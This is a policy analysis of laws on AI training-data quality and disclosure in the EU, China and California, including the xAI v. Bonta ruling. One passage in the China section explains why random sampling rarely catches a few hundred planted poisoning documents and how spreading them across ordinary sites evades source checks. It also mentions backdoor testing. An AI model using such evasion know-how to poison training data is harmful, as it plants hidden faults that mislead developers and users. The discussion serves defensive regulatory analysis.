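Legislators would be safest naming a topic to filter out of training data. O'Brien and colleagues' filter worked because the unwanted knowledge was specific and appeared in a limited set of documents that software could find. The same approach might work for other specialized knowledge, but "harmful content" is too broad a category. A model with a search tool would also need further safeguards.

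The source of the data is also worth naming, though the case for it is less direct because none of these experiments tested a legal rule about sources. A developer who knows which model wrote a set of data can check that model for unwanted traits. Records of which websites supplied the text would not prevent the first attack, but they would let a developer find and remove documents from a source that turned out to be compromised.

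Documentation does not change what a model learns, but investigators need it to find out why a model misbehaves. It would have to include how the developer selected the data and at what stage of training it used them, because timing matters. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their good examples by adding them in the last 1 percent of pretraining.

Requiring each training item to be true would be a poor general rule. The requirement could still be useful for a small fine-tuning set in a field with accepted answers, such as health advice, where Wang and colleagues' results suggest that errors do harm. For pretraining, a correction procedure like the Act's would let companies and other petitioners argue for months over whether a document was accurate, without either side knowing whether correcting it would change the model.

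## The European Union's quality standard for high-risk AI systems

In 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring developers of high-risk AI systems to train and test them on data that was "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". This is close to the rule that the experiments provide evidence against. The EU adopted a softer version in 2024 as Article 10 of the AI Act. Unlike the Information Quality Act, the AI Act binds private companies, and authorities can fine those that break it.

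### How the wording changed

Industry groups and computer scientists objected that nobody could comply with the 2021 draft. Large datasets always contain mistakes, and people can disagree on the right answer, as when two doctors label the same scan differently. Developers sometimes add random errors to protect people's privacy. Completeness was even harder to achieve, because a dataset about people is nearly always a sample, and EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need.

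The two bodies that had to approve the law softened the article in different ways. The Council, which represents national governments, added "to the best extent possible" in 2022. The European Parliament's 2023 text, as quoted in the law firm Baker Botts's advice on preparing for the law, asked for data that was "sufficiently representative, appropriately vetted for errors". The final article draws on both. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The system's intended purpose determines how strictly each requirement applies.

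The phrase "to the best extent possible" applies only to errors and gaps. A company that had cleaned its data as well as possible would still break the rule if the data were not sufficiently representative, so the duty is stricter on representativeness than on accuracy. This fits the experimental evidence fairly well. But the rule sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", and the Commission's plain-language summary of Article 10 omits both qualifications, describing the data as "relevant, representative, and free of errors", though the Commission notes that the summary is not binding.

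### What a provider has to do

Article 10 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market or into use. Some high-risk systems belong to products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery. Others stand alone and count as high-risk in areas the AI Act lists, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement.

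The article covers training data, which developers use to fit a model, validation data, which they use to adjust its settings, and testing data, which they keep apart for a final check. If a provider builds a system without training a model, only the testing data has to meet the standard. According to *Recital 67*, one of the AI Act's explanatory notes, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the standard also covers labels, such as the word "hired" beside an applicant's name.

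Paragraph 2 requires providers to manage their data in ways that suit the system's purpose, and lists eight matters they must address. Paragraph 3 contains the quality standard and also requires the data to have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Providers may combine several datasets to achieve this. Under paragraph 4, the data must reflect the place and setting of use as far as the system's purpose requires. Patient records from one country might therefore not be enough for a diagnostic system sold in another.

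### A hiring model trained on one company's decisions

Suppose an engineering company has accurate records of every job application it received over ten years, 18,000 from men and 2,000 from women. Its managers hired 10 percent of the men but only 5 percent of the women, who were equally qualified. The company trains a model on these decisions and uses it to score new applicants.

A hiring model trained on accurate records will still tend to give women lower scores if the managers in those records hired women less often. Removing applicants' gender may not solve this, since the model can pick up the same pattern from career breaks or the names of colleges. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool, trained on ten years of résumés, that marked down applicants whose résumés contained the word "women's".

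Under paragraph 2, the company would have to explain its design choices, where the records came from, why it first collected them, and how it cleaned and labeled them. It would also have to state what it assumes the data measure. This may matter most, because the number of errors in the dataset depends on that assumption. If "hired" means only that a manager chose the applicant, every label is correct, but if the company treats the label as a measure of ability, many labels are wrong, because managers turned down women who were as able as the men they hired.

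The company must then assess whether it has enough suitable data. It hired only 100 women in ten years, so its records would represent today's applicants poorly if a third of those applicants are now women. The company must also look for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. This would happen if the company retrained the model each year on the people the model recommended, and the first model's bias would then look like new evidence about who makes a good engineer.

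The company has to take "appropriate measures" against any bias it finds, but Article 10 does not specify which ones. It could give the women's records more weight or add data from other employers. It could also train the model on job performance instead of hiring decisions, but it does not know how the people it rejected would have performed, and paragraph 2 requires it to identify that gap too. It might reasonably conclude that its records cannot support a hiring tool.

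Even after all this, the company has to decide what counts as fair. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) gives an example with two groups of 100 applicants. In the first group 50 are qualified, and in the second 20 are. Suppose that in each group a tool recommends 80 percent of the qualified applicants and 10 percent of the unqualified ones.

| | First group | Second group |
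|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Qualified and recommended | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified but recommended | 5 | 8 |
| All recommended | 45 | 24 |
| Share of those recommended who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

The tool makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, but it recommends about half as many people from the second group, and its recommendations there are less reliable. Recommending 30 people from each group would equalize the numbers, but at least ten of those from the second group would be unqualified. When the groups differ like this, no realistic tool can satisfy every measure of fairness, so someone has to choose one. If biased managers decided who counted as qualified, the second group may also have more than 20 qualified people.

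### Who writes the standards

The European Commission asked two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to turn Article 10 and the other requirements into technical standards. Their members are national standards bodies, which appoint experts to a joint committee called JTC 21. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists dataset governance and quality among the subjects it asked the two organizations to cover.

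Companies do not have to follow these standards, but those that do can gain a legal advantage called a presumption of conformity. Once the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers, as the Commission explained in its request to the two organizations. An authority can still try to show that the system breaks the law, but the company no longer has to prove compliance from scratch.

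Two draft standards matter for Article 10, one on datasets and one on bias. The dataset draft defines ways to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. Davenport (2025), who headed the working group responsible for both drafts, outlined them in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The dataset standard would follow a dataset from planning to retirement, with sections on deliberately poisoned data and on keeping testing data independent. Davenport had written "help welcomed" next to the bias draft's section on measures in June 2025, about a year before the duties were due to start.

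That October the organizations adopted emergency measures to finish by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would complete the six most delayed drafts, and that the organizations would skip the final vote on a draft if the public consultation went well. The law firm CMS reported that the drafts on datasets and bias were among those on the fast track, and that critics said a smaller group of drafters would weaken consensus.

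Both drafts were unfinished in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body. The bias draft went out for public comment in October. That month the Commission also cited its first standard under the AI Act, according to Digital Policy Alert, but that standard covers quality management, meaning how a company organizes its compliance work. As of early December 2026, no standard gave companies a presumption that their data complied with Article 10.

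The bias draft leaves the choice of fairness measure to the provider. As Napolitano describes it, the provider identifies the groups at risk, chooses and justifies a measure for each risk, and sets the error it will tolerate before running any tests. It records all this in a "bias profile". Setting the tolerance first is a useful safeguard because it prevents the provider from seeing poor results and then deciding they are good enough. But the draft requires testing only for the data and the system's outputs, and just recommends testing what happens to people once the system is in use.

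### What the digital omnibus changed

The missing standards helped delay the law. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law known as the digital omnibus on AI. That law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), states that compliance had become more burdensome than expected because both the standards and the national arrangements for supervising and assessing AI systems were late.

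The omnibus took effect on July 27, six days before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would have started. Those duties, including Article 10, will now apply from December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. Systems built into regulated products have until August 2, 2028, the trade association Leaseurope reports. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) complains that the EU "only bought (itself) more time" and left in place what she considers excessive demands on high-risk systems.

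The omnibus left the wording of Article 10's quality standard unchanged but removed paragraph 5, which had let providers of high-risk systems process personal information such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. EU data protection law generally prohibits companies from processing such information, but a company cannot easily check whether its hiring model disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing applicants' ethnicity. Paragraph 5 allowed the processing only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. Providers also had to keep the information secure, could not pass it on, and had to delete it once they had corrected the bias.

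The omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a, kept the safeguards, and extended the permission to organizations that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI systems and models. Companies can already rely on it to check for bias before Article 10 applies, but they may have no technical standard to guide them. Davenport's group had left paragraph 5 out of its drafts in 2025, partly because it did not know how to standardize a phrase like "strictly necessary".

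### Whether companies control the test

The atrazine petitioners tried to exclude evidence from unvalidated tests, but the text of the AI Act does not let companies use a missing standard in the same way. Once Article 10 applies, providers must comply whether or not a standard exists, and under the draft standard on bias they would have to show that a system is acceptable. The lack of standards still benefited companies, somewhat as the lack of a validated test could, because it helped persuade legislators to postpone the duty by sixteen months. No one has shown that companies deliberately slowed the drafting, and those that want legal certainty have good reason to want the standards soon.

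It is hard to find out how much influence companies have over the drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. In its reply, the European Commission pointed to a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee, but it held no official figures. The membership list does not show who employs each expert, and the committee's code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about one another's affiliations. Some of the independent experts may also be consultants, and the complainants wanted consultants to name their clients.

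The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on November 25, 2026, without finding maladministration, according to the case page for the European Commission's reply (2026). But *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which her office published two days later, shows that she still wanted a more open process.

The Commission has more power over the finished standards than over the drafting. Its officials attend the committee's meetings as non-voting observers, but the Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and it can write its own specifications instead. It has judged an international standard on AI management unsuitable, partly because that standard treated risk differently from the AI Act. National governments and the European Parliament can also object after the Commission cites a standard.

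Companies may gain more from what the bias standard leaves open, because each could benefit from choosing its own test. The atrazine petitioners, by contrast, would have needed one strict test that bound everybody. The Commission checks that drafts "leave no room for arbitrary choices", and a provider that has to justify its measure of fairness is not choosing arbitrarily. But two providers could give good reasons for different measures and reach opposite conclusions about the same hiring data. The description of the draft on StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* also counts as bias whatever is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", where the deployer is the organization that uses the system.

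### Enforcement

Before selling or using a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. For hiring tools and most other stand-alone systems, the provider does this itself. It writes technical documentation that covers the data, signs a declaration that the system complies, and keeps these documents for ten years. Napolitano points out that providers can also decide that a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk.

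Each country appoints market surveillance authorities, which can check this work later. They can demand the documentation and, where necessary, the datasets. They can also order a provider to fix a system or take it off the market. A provider that breaks Article 10 could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or, for smaller companies, whichever is lower). These powers are much stronger than any in the Information Quality Act, but they depend on the authority knowing which systems to inspect. The documentation may not reveal a problem if a company has sincerely misjudged its own data.

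A rejected applicant can do little under the AI Act, and she may not suspect that anything went wrong. She can complain to the authority and, where a high-risk system helped decide her case, ask the employer to explain the system's role. But Article 10 gives her no right to see the training data or have it corrected. Only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile, so she would not learn which measure of fairness the provider had chosen or how much error it had accepted.

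Two recent rulings against Facebook suggest that equality law may help her more, if somebody investigates. The campaign group Global Witness found that in France the platform had shown advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93 percent of the time, but those for mechanics only 6 percent of the time. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France ruled in 2025 that this was discriminatory. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French ruling. Global Witness measured who saw the advertisements, which outsiders could do without access to the data Facebook's algorithm had learned from.

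### General-purpose models

Article 10 does not apply to general-purpose models as such. The AI Act covers them in a separate chapter, which requires their developers to publish a summary of their training data but sets no standard for its quality. The separate treatment is sensible because Article 10 judges data by the system's intended purpose. For an engineering company's hiring system, one can ask whether ten years of applications represent the people who apply now, but nobody can say what population a model should represent when people use it to write poems, fix software and answer medical questions.

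The difficulty arises when a company builds a high-risk system on such a model. If the company fine-tunes a chatbot on past job applications, Article 10 clearly covers the applications. It is less clear whether the article also covers the trillions of tokens another company used to pretrain the model, and the company doing the fine-tuning could not inspect them anyway. If the company does no training and only instructs the chatbot to rank applicants, it could argue that only its testing data has to meet the standard.

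With good testing data, the company could still give the chatbot pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and see whether the rankings change. This would reveal some prejudices that the model picked up in pretraining. But the company could not correct the pretraining data. The developer could, but Article 10 does not require it to. The omnibus narrowed this gap only slightly. Developers of general-purpose models may now use sensitive personal data to look for bias, under strict conditions, but Article 10 still does not require them to look.

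## China's numerical tests for training data

China has set numerical pass marks for training data, and they cover the pretraining data behind public chatbots. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets no pass mark and mostly doesn't apply to general-purpose models.

The tests grew out of a vague duty in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Since August 15, 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to take "effective measures" to improve their training data and increase its "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". The measures don't define these words. An earlier draft, the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, would have required companies to "be able to ensure" these qualities. China softened that impossible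 guarantee, as the EU did with its own.

Inspectors can make a company explain where its training data came from and how it labeled the data. Where other laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning or order corrections, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Companies and universities that develop models without offering them to the public are exempt.

### The pass marks

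The numbers came from TC260, the cybersecurity committee of China's national standards body. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) set three tests for "illegal and unhealthy information" and related risks.

| Test | What the company checks | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source | Data from that source, before and after collecting it | No more than 5% bad |
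| Manual sample | At least 4,000 items, chosen at random | At least 96% acceptable |
| Software sample | At least 10% of all the data | At least 98% acceptable |

Two national standards that took effect on November 1, 2025 kept these numbers. The broader one, GB/T 45654, also covers models and their answers. China's market regulator (SAMR) and standards administration (SAC) issued it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It applies the 4,000-item sample separately to each type of data, such as text or images. Its drafters included Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, alongside universities and state institutes.

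GB/T 45654 is a recommended standard, as the letters GB/T indicate. It sets the 5 percent limit in its main text and puts the two sampling tests in an appendix "for reference".

That limit decides whether a company may use a source at all. The company must also filter all its data before training, so it may not train on the bad 5 percent of a source that passes. The result depends on what counts as a source, which can be a website or a whole dataset. If 60,000 of a forum's 1 million pages are bad, the forum fails at 6 percent. If the company instead gets the same 1 million pages in an open dataset with 9 million clean ones, the dataset passes at 0.6 percent.

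### Two meanings of quality

The 5 percent limit applies to 29 of the 31 risks listed in GB/T 45654, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. It does not measure accuracy, because it leaves out grossly inaccurate content and content too unreliable to help the user. The standard treats these two risks mainly as problems for services such as medical advice.

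A true account of the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 could therefore count as bad data, while a page with the wrong boiling point for ethanol would not. False information does count if it is also harmful, because the 29 risks include "false and harmful information". The 2024 document's 96 percent test covers all 31 risks, so gross inaccuracy has some weight in that test.

The rules for labeled data show the same priorities. A company must relabel a batch if it finds inaccurate labels, but must discard the batch if it finds illegal or unhealthy content. Like China, the United States has given quality a political meaning, by putting political conditions on the AI its government buys.

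The second standard, GB/T 45652, is SAMR and SAC's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), which puts more emphasis on facts. It requires companies to assess whether their training data are authentic, but gives no method or pass mark. Its rules for fine-tuning are stricter. Companies must check for factual errors, and those using data from a specialized field must also look for misleading or invented content. If they train on text that another AI wrote, they must assess it for false information. Stricter rules for fine-tuning are sensible because fine-tuning sets are much smaller.

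### What 4,000 documents can show

Suppose a company has a corpus of 10 billion documents and its staff read a random sample of 4,000. At two minutes per document, this would take one person about 133 hours. The sample can meet the 96 percent threshold with up to 160 failures. The same failure rate across the whole corpus would mean 400 million bad documents.

The sample measures the overall share of bad documents quite well. If 3 percent of the corpus is bad, the corpus will almost certainly pass. If 5 percent is bad, the sample will contain about 200 bad documents on average, and the corpus will have about a 1 in 500 chance of passing.

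A company that checks 4,000 random documents and finds no bad ones can be 95 percent confident only that less than about 0.075 percent of its corpus is bad. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, that could still be about 7.5 million bad documents. If a share *p* of the documents is bad, the chance that the sample includes none of them is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.075 percent.

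Sampling is very unlikely to catch a few planted documents. About 250 were enough to poison the models in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If an attacker hides that many in a corpus of 10 billion documents, the chance that a random sample of 4,000 includes even one is about 1 in 10,000 (4,000 × 250 ÷ 10 billion).

The software sample would cover 1 billion documents and probably include about 25 of the planted ones. But the software checks for banned keywords and content that resembles the listed risks, and a planted document may contain neither. Even if it flagged all 25, the corpus would pass, because the 98 percent pass mark allows 20 million failures.

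Only the manual sample provides an independent check on the filtering. For the software test, a company builds its own keyword list of at least 10,000 entries and its own classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. Under GB/T 45654, it should use classifiers both to filter the data and to assess the result. If it removes everything its software flags and then runs the same software on what is left, it will find almost nothing, however much the software missed.

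Sampling catches sources with a large share of bad pages. If 30 percent of a website's pages break the rules, a random sample of 100 will almost always include more than five bad ones, and the company must reject the site. A small site where an attacker had put 250 openly illegal documents would probably be rejected too, but the documents would probably get through if the attacker spread them over many ordinary sites.

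GB/T 45652 only recommends that companies look for poisoned data, and an assessor may skip that item. GB/T 45654 partly makes up for this by requiring regular checks of the trained model for backdoors, which are hidden faults that an attacker can trigger.

### Registration before release

The tests matter because a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. Most public chatbots fall into this category. TC260 tells companies to submit their assessment report when they file.

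The company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it does the work itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance must sign the report. The report marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable. If the company does not meet a requirement, it must explain why and, if its measures fell short, how it plans to comply. TC260's document does not specify whether the regulator would then refuse the filing.

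The report also covers the model's answers. At least 90 percent of its answers to a sample of 1,000 test questions must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse. It must also refuse no more than 5 percent of a second set that it is supposed to answer, which includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics.

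Companies had completed 748 filings by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) puts the total at 1,245 by October 31, 2026. Local offices had also registered 955 applications that use a model already on file. The notice does not include the number of refusals or any test results, so outsiders cannot tell how often bad data has kept a model off the market.

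### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have acted mostly against unregistered services and harmful output. In a campaign that began in April 2025, they dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in about two months (Jiang, *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*, 2025). The campaign focused on misuse such as deepfakes. Unregistered services were one of six targets in Shanghai, where regulators had about 2,700 AI agents taken down (TechNode, *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms*, 2025).

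A second campaign, in 2026, focused more on data. Its first phase targeted unsafe training data as well as unregistered models, according to 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026). Regulators dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and took down nine open-source datasets, according to the official report reprinted in 法商实验室's *D@ta｜中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The report does not explain what was wrong with the datasets. Regulators in Zhejiang province also had companies fix safety problems in their training data.

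Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) describes ten enforcement cases that regulators publicized, and none concerns the quality of training data. In one, regulators gave a company a warning for offering several companies' models through its websites without a security assessment. In another, they took an app offline because it did not label AI-generated content and had not met the assessment rules.

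According to 每日经济新闻's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026), the Ministry of Public Security inspected registered models in 2026 and found that most operators still concentrated on making the model "say fewer wrong things". They could not show that they controlled its output or their data. The ministry called registration an entry procedure rather than proof of safety. It found that the most common form of sham compliance was buying security equipment and leaving it unused, or announcing rules and not following them. It also warned that if a company cannot prove it followed a policy, that policy may count as evidence against the company.

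### Why Chinese models avoid some subjects

Chinese chatbots often refuse political questions or repeat official positions. Filtered pretraining data could cause this, but so could later training or software that blocks answers.

Filtered text can affect a model. In 2021 Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts compared simple language models trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, with others trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia. The Wikipedia models associated democracy with more positive words. These models only represented the meanings of words, though, and had no further training to answer questions.

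DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, provides evidence for the other two explanations. Users of the company's app saw it begin answering sensitive questions and then delete the answers, which suggests a separate filter on the output. People who ran the downloadable model on other computers avoided that filter, but the model still refused some questions and repeated official positions on others, so training must explain part of its behavior.

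The following month, Perplexity, an American search company, trained R1 further on roughly 40,000 prompts about censored subjects and reported that the new version answered such questions. This suggests that R1 had learned much of the information in pretraining and was later trained to withhold it. But Perplexity's examples may have supplied some of the facts.

In a 2026 article in *PNAS Nexus*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compared Chinese and foreign models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused to answer far more often, and the gap remained when the researchers asked in English. Censorship of the Chinese-language web therefore probably does not explain the whole gap, although developers may filter English text too.

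Together, these results suggest that later training and output filters account for much of what users notice. Companies have reason to use both, because the registration tests require them to show that a model answers and refuses the right questions. No published experiment appears to have trained the same model with and without the filtering that the Chinese standards require, so nobody knows how much the data tests add.

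### The case for fixed numbers

China's approach still avoids several weaknesses of the other laws. A judge could not tell from the Information Quality Act when an agency had to correct something, and European companies will choose their own measures of fairness. A Chinese developer knows before it starts that 161 failures in a sample of 4,000 is too many. The test is inexpensive, and an inspector can repeat the count on a fresh sample. The developer also has a strong reason to pass, because it must register before it can launch.

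Inspectors may not repeat the count in practice. CSET, the Georgetown University research center that translated GB/T 45654, considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter requirements, because its AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

The record-keeping rules may be more useful than the pass marks. Under GB/T 45652, companies must record the web addresses of pages they collect, and the name and supplier of datasets they get from others. For AI-generated text used in fine-tuning, they must record which company's service generated it, which version, and when. A developer would need these records to trace data from a compromised source or from a model with a hidden trait. The Ministry of Public Security has also advised companies to focus less on whether they have a data policy and more on whether they can trace their data and explain how they used them.

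## Laws that require disclosure of training data

Chinese developers keep their data records for themselves and for regulators. California and the European Union require developers to publish a description of their training data. Neither disclosure law sets a quality standard, so a developer can comply while training on inaccurate, outdated or abusive text.

### What California requires

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content. A developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website before it offers a system to Californians, even if the system is free. The requirement also applies to systems released since January 1, 2022, including those that few people still use, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

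The law also applies to companies that substantially modify someone else's system, for example by fine-tuning it in a way that materially changes its performance. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (Goodwin, 2026) therefore advises companies that adapt other developers' models to check whether the disclosure requirement applies to them. The law has no general exemption for small companies or for models that anyone can download (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). It exempts only systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and defense or national security systems available only to a federal entity.

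AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects enforcement through California's Unfair Competition Law, probably by the Attorney General. If the state sues under that law, it can seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private individuals can sue only if they have lost money or property, so someone whose only complaint is that a training data summary is too vague probably could not sue. The Attorney General had issued no guidance by January 2026, though the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance.

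### What the first summaries reveal

The legislature listed twelve topics that a summary must address but did not specify how much detail each needed. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in five short paragraphs.

| Topic in the law | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, partners' data, data from users and human trainers, synthetic data |
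| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help the systems understand language and the world |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Copyright, trademark or patent protection | Some data may be under copyright, and some is in the public domain |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Some comes through partnerships |
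| Personal information | Some data may include it |
| Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it |
| Cleaning and processing, and their purpose | "A variety of techniques", to improve performance and accuracy |
| When the developer collected the data | From about 2018, and still collecting |
| When it first used the data | 2021 |
| Use of synthetic data | Yes |

Readers cannot learn from OpenAI's disclosure which websites the company used, whether its chatbots and image generators learned from different data, or what the cleaning removed. The dates are also hard to interpret. OpenAI says it first used its datasets in 2021, but it released GPT-3, a well-known language model, in 2020. It may have counted only the datasets behind systems that the law covers.

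Goodwin contrasts OpenAI's short text with a more structured summary from Anthropic. But according to Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Anthropic's file still had "DRAFT" in its title, and a detection program classed the text as entirely AI-generated. Such programs make mistakes, and a summary written by AI can be accurate. Still, the word "DRAFT" in the title suggests that Anthropic didn't expect a regulator to read the file closely.

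Inflection AI, a smaller developer, numbered its answers by topic in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025). It says the datasets' purpose is to further its mission to build models that "unite emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)", which answers the question, but in promotional language.

### The EU's template

The EU asks developers for more precise information. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Developers have until August 2, 2027, to publish summaries for older ones.

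The template has tick boxes for the amount of text, images, audio and video, followed by questions about six kinds of source: public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and anything else. Developers must name the large public datasets they used. They must also list the top 10 percent of the web domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content they took, though smaller companies can list fewer.

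OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and much more useful than the company's California summary. OpenAI names Common Crawl as a source of text and GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data. Knowing which models generated the data would help an investigator check for subliminal learning. But OpenAI also used "specialized internal and third-party models", which it does not name.

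The template calls for domain names, but OpenAI lists only types of website, such as patent repositories, legal resources and "region-specific portals". It ticked "other", rather than "yes" or "no", when asked whether it had licensed data from rights holders. It says its crawled data goes back to about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed, but it told Californians that it started collecting data in about 2018. OpenAI does not explain the difference, though the older data may come from web archives that others compiled.

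The size bands are also too wide to be informative. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold range, and the top band has no upper limit. Maynard compared the published summaries in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* and found that the questions about sources revealed real differences between developers, while the bands often grouped very different models together.

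The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, order a developer to comply, and impose fines as high as those for breaking Article 10. Developers seem to have responded to these powers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) are both first versions, last updated on July 29 and July 30, respectively. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 the previous December, after the duty to publish began but before anyone could fine it for a breach. The missing domain names would be an obvious first target for the AI Office.

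### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued California Attorney General Rob Bonta on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. To get one, xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request on March 4, 2026. AI Law Wiki's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that he still found xAI had standing, because the state might enforce the law against it and had not promised not to. People who sued under the Information Quality Act often failed to establish standing. A company that must publish information has an obvious injury to show a court, but people who want the information often do not.

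xAI's first claim concerned trade secrets. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can be property. xAI argued that its choice of datasets was valuable because rivals did not know it. If OpenAI learned that xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, it would "almost certainly acquire" the dataset too, according to the filing described in PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*.

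Sokhansanj thinks the law could be more open to this claim because it reaches back to 2022, when developers had more reason to expect that they could keep their data secret. But the claim depends on how much detail the state demands. LawAI, a legal research group, accepts that xAI probably has valuable secrets about handling data, but doubts that a high-level summary would reveal them. Bernal found that xAI had offered no proof of unique datasets or processes that disclosure would make worthless. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". He also noted that xAI could seek compensation later if a taking occurred.

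xAI's vagueness claim also failed. The company objected that the law does not define "dataset" or "data point" and that its list of topics is not exhaustive, so a developer cannot know when it has written enough. Bernal answered that the list was precise and that xAI seemed "to understand and use with ease" the word "dataset" in its own complaint. He left some uncertainties for later, including whether the law treats data used in "training" differently from data used in "development".

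### Facts, opinions and commercial speech

The First Amendment claim matters most for other laws. It protects people and companies from being made to speak as well as from censorship, and courts apply three main tests to laws that compel speech:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state must have a compelling interest and a law narrowly designed to serve it. Few laws survive.
- Under *Central Hudson*, a 1980 case about commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
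- Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, the state can generally require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" unless the duty is unjustified or unduly burdensome.

xAI wanted strict scrutiny. It argued that commercial speech means speech that proposes a sale, which a description of datasets does not. Bernal disagreed, as the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show. He relied on Ninth Circuit decisions that count a compelled disclosure as commercial speech if it informs people about a transaction they might make. Someone choosing a chatbot for medical questions, for example, might want to know whether its developer had trained it on medical data.

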